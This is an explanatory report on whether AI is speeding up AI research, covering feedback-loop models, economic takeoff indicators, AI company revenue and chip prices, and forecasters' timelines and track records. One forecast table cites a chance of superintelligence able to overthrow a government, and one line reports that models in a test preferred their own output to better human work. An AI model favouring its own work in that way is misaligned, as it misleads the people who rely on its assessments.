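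### A loop that works for a while

The feedback loop could also be strong enough to run away today but too weak in a few years. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce growth spurts.

Suppose training has two steps that cost the same. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of 1.8. Making that step a hundred times cheaper raises the factor to only 1.98, and it can never reach 2 unless the other step improves too. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

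During such a spurt, r would be above 1, and each improvement would bring the next one sooner. An observer could measure everything correctly and still be wrong to expect the acceleration to continue.

The loop might also keep running but improve only some abilities. AI research needs skill at making programs faster and training runs cheaper, and a computer can quickly check the results of such work. If progress in these skills didn't carry over to less clearly defined work, AI could accelerate its own development without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

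### Naam: five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to run away. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he doesn't expect it to run away soon.

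Naam argues that real-world research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, and that progress on it looks nothing like the progress in METR's time horizons. He also thinks impressive scores hide sharply diminishing returns, because sustaining the pace takes exponentially more resources. Ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. In September he saw no sign of runaway acceleration and argued that OpenAI's data showed how weak the feedback loop was.

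A chart of the loop's strength near the start of his article links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, the strength of the loop is a product of three factors:

loop strength = (efficiency gained from more research) × (research gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from efficiency)

Each of the three factors is a ratio of percentage changes, and the loop sustains itself if their product is above 1. The first factor is r. The other two are needed because AI does not yet do all the research, so doubling the efficiency of its software does not double the research effort.

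Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point of AI capability on the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much faster AI engineers say they work. On these numbers, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, a much smaller gap than Naam's. If the rest of their model is right, a fivefold to tenfold gap would mean that each point makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive.

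Their own estimate is rough too. METR's note calls the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also think the 9% has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

A loop that is too weak to run away still speeds up progress. Suppose staff and chips produce a gain of 10 points, and the loop has a strength of 0.2. The 10 points lead to another 2, which lead to another 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. If staff and chips keep growing as before, progress settles at 1.25 times the pace it would have without the loop.

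| Loop strength | Total from a 10-point gain | Lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 25 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which gives a lasting speed-up of at most 25%. Less than six weeks after he published it, METR reported a doubling at Anthropic. If AI caused all of that doubling and it lasts, the loop there has a strength of about 0.5. That would seriously undermine Naam's estimate but weaken his conclusion less, because the loop would still be only half as strong as it needs to be to run away.

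The doubling may also be temporary. When AI suddenly becomes more useful, as it did with coding agents, research speeds up at once, but the faster pace takes time to use up the easy discoveries. A weak feedback loop could therefore double the pace for a while before progress slowed again. One year of data from Anthropic can't rule this out.

Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's article on his blog, called the argument cogent but said it rested on many assumptions. He was not sure the answer mattered much in practice, since he expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion. By November, he had grown more sceptical that discussions of AI safety should centre on the question (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). The example of a feedback loop that fades but still makes software 200 times as efficient partly supports him.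 But an explosion would leave people much less time to react, so it matters even if AI would eventually become just as capable without one.

### Cotra: superintelligence within a year

Cotra thinks METR's findings could mean the feedback loop is about to run away. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. By her estimate, Anthropic's researchers already work about ten times as fast with AI. As AI improves, they should get faster still, and the extra research should bring the next improvement even sooner.

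The extrapolation assumes that AI's help grows faster than research gets harder, which may not be true. By Cotra's own reasoning, the labour uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace. If holding that pace required the uplift to rise from 10 to 40 over the next year, progress would slow down even with a threefold rise to 30.

Cotra calls the extrapolation behind her estimate naive and makes it conditional on compounding. She says the true uplift could plausibly be substantially more or less than ten. She still considers METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thinks it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected.

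Davidson regards METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does. Even if full automation arrived next year, progress could still slow afterwards if r turned out to be 0.7.

### How much does each gain help?

Naam and Cotra agree that AI already helps with research and that ideas get harder to find. They differ most on how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity. In its note, METR calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop.

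Cotra's figure can be converted to Naam's units. Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points in the year to October 2026. If AI provided no help at the start of that year and a tenfold uplift at the end, each point made researchers about 8% more productive. That is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, and about three to five times Naam's implied 1.5% to 3%. AI was surely already helping at the start of the year, which lowers the figure.

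These comparisons are rough. They assume that a point on Anthropic's index means the same as a point on Epoch AI's. The 8% and the 9% also describe how much faster people work, and research as a whole speeds up by less if researchers have to wait for experiments.

Even an 8% gain in research productivity per point is well short of the 15% the loop needs to sustain itself. At 29 points a year, a 15% gain per point would make research almost 60 times as productive after one year. A tenfold uplift is therefore not enough to support Cotra's extrapolation. Each new point would also have to raise productivity by a larger percentage than the last, at least until the gain passed 15%.

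Naam drew on OpenAI's data, while Cotra relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic. They may disagree partly because AI is helping one company more than the other.

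## Does the economy show signs of a takeoff?

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies invested heavily in AI. But over the whole year, output and productivity grew at an ordinary pace, while the AI industry's own figures were much more unusual.

Economic data are hard to game, which makes them a useful check on benchmarks and staff surveys. A developer can tune a model to a benchmark much more easily than it can get thousands of businesses to keep paying for something that doesn't work. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark for this reason.

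A takeoff would show up in economic data only after a delay. Businesses need time to try a new tool, learn its faults and change how they work. An AI company's own researchers can start using a new model months before any customer can buy it, and even a huge speed-up in the work of a few thousand people barely changes national output. So although explosive growth would be strong evidence of a takeoff, ordinary growth is only weak evidence that one hasn't begun.

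### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed the best-known economic tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined the singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI would make economic growth rise rapidly.

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software that improve very quickly. If they are poor substitutes, cheaper computing eventually stops mattering because the number of workers limits production. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity above 1), production shifts towards computers. Growth then keeps accelerating, because the economy can produce more computers but not more people. His 2017 draft includes a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After about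 70 years, growth is too high to fit on the draft's chart. Wages also soar, although by then almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus then listed six things that should happen if the real economy were on this path. The table takes his results from the draft, which used American data up to about 2015. The recent evidence comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly tracker that builds on his tests.

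| What should happen | Nordhaus's result | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous, elasticity near 1 | No timely, consistent estimates |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative, growth peaked in the 1950s | Labour productivity up 2.3% a year since 2019, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle |
| Capital's share of income rises | Weakly positive | Labour's share is the lowest since records began in 1947 |
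| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative | Stanford dropped this test because a takeoff could push the ratio either way |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Weakly positive | Still rising |
| Statistics miss more and more productivity growth | Negative | No regular estimates |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus calculated how long the trends would need to continue. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other trend would need to continue for more than a century.

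The latest figures hardly change that date. Labour received 52.7% of output in American business outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47.3% for everything else. At Nordhaus's pace, that remaining share would take another 70 years to reach 80%.

But straight-line projections are a poor way to predict when a singularity might occur, because they assume that the trend won't accelerate. Nordhaus called them "a primitive exercise". In a forum discussion of his paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that the paper relied on fairly little, short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. The tests are better at showing whether an economic explosion is already under way than at predicting when one might start.

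Nordhaus's sixth test partly addresses the objection that economic statistics are missing the revolution. According to Khanna's *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026), Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate, believes the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in them. If a shoe factory's software improves greatly and statisticians fail to notice, the factory will still make more shoes with the same recorded inputs, so its productivity will rise. Nordhaus looked for broad gains of this kind outside the computing industries and found none up to 2014. However, his test would miss free benefits, such as good medical advice from a chatbot.

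### One good quarter

The 4.3% growth rate comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4%. Quarterly growth also varies a lot. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts rates as low as 0.1% in early 2025 and 0.2% at the end of that year.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year it rose by 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year, so any replacement of workers by AI has not yet been fast enough to reduce total hours.

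Productivity at corporations outside finance rose by a remarkable 5.0% over the year, which could be a sign of a takeoff. But manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%, and one year's figures for part of the economy are weak evidence of a trend. The estimates can also change substantially. In a single revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth across all non-farm business by 1.3 percentage points, more than the difference between average productivity growth in this business cycle and the last.

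AI clearly contributed to the strong quarter, but mostly through spending on building it. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, according to the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, and total business investment at 12.7%. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it turns out to be useful. Part of the spending goes on imported chips, which add nothing to American output.

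An AI-driven economic explosion would look very different. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy then grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even that growth is slower than the 19% a year required for Christiano's four-year doubling. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which would be very hard to detect in such noisy quarterly figures.

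The Stanford researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" when they updated their tracker on 1 July. They rated six of their 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

A share that was rising long before modern AI, and has simply kept rising, can still get the top rating, "strong". The researchers compare each indicator with its level in 2010, as estimated from the earlier trend, rather than with where that trend would have led by now. They chose this baseline so that a lasting trend would count as evidence.

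Real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) are a more forward-looking indicator. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. The Stanford researchers upgraded this indicator from neutral in the June tracker to mild evidence in July. But government borrowing and central bank policy also affect real rates, so a small rise is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

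### Revenue and data centres

The AI companies' revenue is growing far faster than any national economy ever has. Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share increased. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Todd wondered whether it would keep growing that much faster than OpenAI once it had caught up and could no longer gain by taking market share.

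By the third quarter, the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth rates had narrowed. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion, but its growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to a person familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If that increase is from the previous quarter, a year at the same pace would multiply OpenAI's revenue by about five. Growth is still extraordinary, but the two companies' results no longer point clearly to acceleration.

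Together they took in $27 billion, a rate of $108 billion a year. That is about a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries, which helps explain why such fast growth hardly affects the national figures. If revenue kept growing fivefold every year, it would reach $13.5 trillion in three years, more than a third of today's American GDP. Within about three years, either revenue growth will slow sharply or the national statistics will look very different.

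Large technology firms are investing as if revenue will keep rising fast. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, up from about $150 billion in 2023, and should spend roughly twice the 2025 amount in 2026. Wachter and Wachter say the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

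Anthropic's commitments are even larger relative to its revenue. It has promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

Spending on this scale shows that the companies' managers and backers believe in rapid growth. Their belief is some evidence for it, since they stand to lose a lot of money if they're wrong. But investors also spent heavily on railways in the 1840s and on fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and many of them lost their money even though the technology was useful.

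### Why a rising chip price could matter

The hourly rent of an AI chip depends on the value of the work it can do and on how many chips there are. Rents have historically fallen by about 30% a year, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. In spring 2026 Todd noticed that rents had risen by 30% in four months. Nvidia's H100, an older but widely used AI chip, was renting for around $2 an hour at the time.

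By mid-October, the average H100 rental price was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the old trend had continued, an H100 that had rented for $2 an hour would have cost about $1.70 by then.

A takeoff could drive up the rent for AI chips. If an hour on a chip produces $3 worth of work and a better model raises that to $30, companies that want to run the model will bid up the rent, because nobody can build ten times as many chips overnight. During a takeoff, AI software would keep improving faster than factories could add chips, so even ageing chips could become more valuable.

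Todd thinks chip rents could go much higher. He estimates that all the computing power in the world could run only about 100 million AI workers with GPT-5's abilities. If such workers could do any remote job as well as a person, they would be too scarce for their price to fall far below that of human labour, which he puts at about $50 an hour for American office work. An H100 can run about ten workers at GPT-5's level, so when it rents for $2.74 an hour, each worker costs about 27 cents an hour. Today's rents are far below what his argument predicts for AI that can fully replace office workers.

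Rents could also rise without any speed-up in AI progress. Millions of people may have discovered that existing coding agents are useful. Data centres may be late, or short of electricity or memory chips. Companies that expect a shortage may reserve more chips than they need and so create one. A few big buyers with urgent needs can also push up prices. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, enough to turn the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

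Better software can lower the rent on chips. If a new method lets each chip do twice as much work, but customers want only 50% more work done, some chips will stand idle. The economist John Quiggin thinks AI's effect on the economy depends on how much demand grows as prices fall. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he points out that for decades demand for computation has grown just about fast enough to offset falling prices, so the share of the economy spent on computing has stayed roughly constant. If demand now grows faster than prices fall, AI could take over the economy. If it doesn't, AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, leave others largely unchanged, and lose its investors most of their money. Quiggin finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says nobody can tell for sure.

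Nordhaus's data mildly support him. Among 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of people's budgets. But information technology's share kept rising as its prices fell.

Chip rental prices are also too noisy for short-term changes to mean much. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the last week of November, the estimated rent of Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of the more expensive B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. A rise that lasted a year or more while many new chips came into use would be much harder to explain without better AI.

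### How much paid work can AI do?

Sales and rents reflect what people expect from AI as well as what it can do. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures the work itself by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

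That seems hard to reconcile with Hong's test the same month, in which no model, including Fable 5.2, ever met Epoch AI's standard for its staff. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) gave models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right across all repeated attempts and slightly different versions of each question.

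All three results can be true because the tests set different tasks and count success differently. A freelance project usually comes with a brief and ends with a product that a client can inspect. Epoch AI's work relies much more on judgement about what is worth finding out. Its graders gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, but a research report can be 82% right and still miss the main finding. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, which is a lower standard than Epoch AI sets for its staff.

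A model can be very good at easy questions and still fail at most freelance jobs, because small errors on easy steps can add up in longer work.

Unreliable AI can be worth paying for, as long as checking its work is cheap. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project. An AI attempt costs $20, checking it costs $150, and the client hires the freelancer whenever the AI fails.

| AI success rate | Average cost per project |
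|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,145 |
| 21% | $960 |
| 41.3% | $757 |
| 90% | $270 |

At these invented prices, trying AI first would have wasted money at the success rate of October 2025, but would save about a quarter of the cost at today's best rate. AI is worth using only above a success rate of 17%, so progress below that rate would not affect spending. Economic data can therefore show no effect from years of improvement and then change quickly.

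The checking will probably need people for some time. In Hong's test, models tended to prefer their own output to better human work.

### Does slow adoption limit a takeoff?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economy will change slowly even if AI improves quickly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from diffusion, in which people and organizations adopt those products and reorganize around them. Diffusion has taken decades for earlier general-purpose technologies. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

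In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) applies similar reasoning to this year's data. He doesn't expect the AI boom to show up in the productivity figures until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it.

Judging by sales, AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did. But buying AI is only the first step in adopting it, and Narayanan's more recent argument, that people's work between well-specified tasks will remain a bottleneck, doesn't depend on slow adoption. Nordhaus uses aeroplane pilots to show how much the last human in a process can matter. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot altogether. If AI is still only reducing the human work in most jobs rather than eliminating it, measured productivity will rise only modestly, however impressive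 the AI is.

The usual reply is that a takeoff doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy, because AI can speed up AI research without spreading widely first. The company that makes the model also uses it, so it doesn't have to find customers or satisfy a hospital's regulators, and its staff are unusually willing to change how they work. The past year fits this reply well. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, while national productivity grew by 2.4%.

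But AI companies depend on the wider economy for money and chips. Anthropic can't pay for $895 billion of computing power unless its customers find much more for AI to do. Slow adoption would therefore restrain a takeoff that needed ever more chips but do little to stop one that ran on better software alone, while Narayanan's bottleneck could restrain both.

Most industries can't avoid delays between inventing a tool and relying on it. AI research has so few of these delays that Anthropic is experimenting with adding one, by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next.

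## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Published forecasts of when AI could take over AI research, or all office work, range from next year to the second half of the century. Much of the spread comes from people forecasting different events, but they also disagree about how fast progress will be. Their past results only partly help to settle that disagreement. Over the last two years, most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while some of the boldest predictions about its effects on the world were too early.

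### Which event, and by when?

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

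In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put the chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029 at only 50%. METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's minds more than anything else did. They took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

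By extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, the group projected the milestone for July or September 2027, so the 2027 forecast does not depend on runaway acceleration. When the group instead extended the speed-ups that staff report, it projected mid-2028.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, also changed his mind this autumn. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

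Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

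The newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers April and May 2026 and gives much later dates. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The survey sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

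The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would agree, the median date was 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The survey closed before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, and before METR reported on Anthropic.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
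|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
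| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

A forecast can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the event being forecast. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, according to Sarma and colleagues. Probably few of the researchers had a firm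 date in mind for either.

### How fast would the takeoff be?

Few surveys cover how fast progress would become. The best exception is METR (2025), which worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about the chance of a threefold acceleration. Specifically, they estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answers were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

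The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they were asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Neither group thought that AI this good at research would probably triple the pace. The experts thought it probably would if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers altogether, but some superforecasters remained sceptical.

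The threefold acceleration looks more likely now than it did in 2025. The ECI rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, which adds up to 48 points in six years. Anthropic's own index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which would add up to 58 points in two years. This comparison is very rough, because it mixes two indexes, index points are not effective compute, and the faster pace has lasted only one year at one company.

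The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of several extreme events, such as a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than 30 years (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was about two (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*).

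### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel changed his mind mainly because of how fast AI improved at mathematics. He writes that models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition in 2024, and that by this autumn they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Toby Ord objects that almost nothing so far suggests models can pose deep questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved the Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

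He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. A proof that brings no understanding can disappoint mathematicians, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. If a model tries thousands of combinations of known ideas and finds one that makes training cheaper, the company benefits even if nobody can explain why it works.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its main ingredient, attention, was already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told Patel how people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that had read everything might have combined the existing ideas sooner.

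The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weakest in how ideas are tested. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, but testing a new design means training a model. AI could therefore be as good at research as it is at mathematics and still have to wait for experiments.

Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is totally wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He expects AI to automate AI research first and then use the faster progress to overcome such weaknesses.

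### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Erdil thinks his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is over the software intelligence explosion. Such an explosion would require AI to keep improving through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He considers the evidence for this insufficient and gives it perhaps a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

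His median of 2040 for full automation is consistent with that. If the software loop keeps accelerating, AI could pass human experts within a few years. Otherwise, progress will depend on more chips and data, which take much longer to get. A forecast that combines both possibilities can have a substantial chance of an early date and still have a late median.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot afterwards, and weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do to disappear. He and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even Erdil's is high enough to require a serious plan.

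### Too slow about benchmarks and mathematics

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she added a few because progress might have sped up. She gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Nobody can score either forecast precisely yet.

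Ryan Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That also looks too low compared with METR's estimate for Anthropic, although the top of his range matches the low end of METR's plausible range. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for a tournament on long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

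The same thing happened with the institute's newer panel. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, a reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

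In spring 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

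AI has caught up with forecasters faster than some of them expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. In July 2026 the institute concluded that the best AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on its test.

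At least one benchmark forecast was too high. Participants in another survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%.

### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known dated scenario. It describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was the year the authors considered most likely at the time, but their median dates were somewhat later.

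| Milestone in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| Annual revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026 | About $65 billion for Anthropic |

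The revenue figures are for a year at the current pace. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, their preliminary estimate had risen to 75%. They were grading their own scenario, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure to 75%.

Time horizon forecasts can be hard to grade. METR's measurements were slightly ahead of a typical path from the 2025 model, but well behind the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

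In February, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was behind the AI 2027 scenario. In November, they calculated that it was five months ahead. They don't yet know why their model failed to predict the change. AI 2027 was too early on most developments in its first year. It underestimated revenue, and possibly also how soon AI would speed up AI progress, the feedback loop at the centre of its story.

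### Predictions that came too early

AI researchers have made overconfident forecasts since the field began. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a site that tracks whether famous predictions come true, has more recent examples. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. In the four that did not come true, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to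 join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code.

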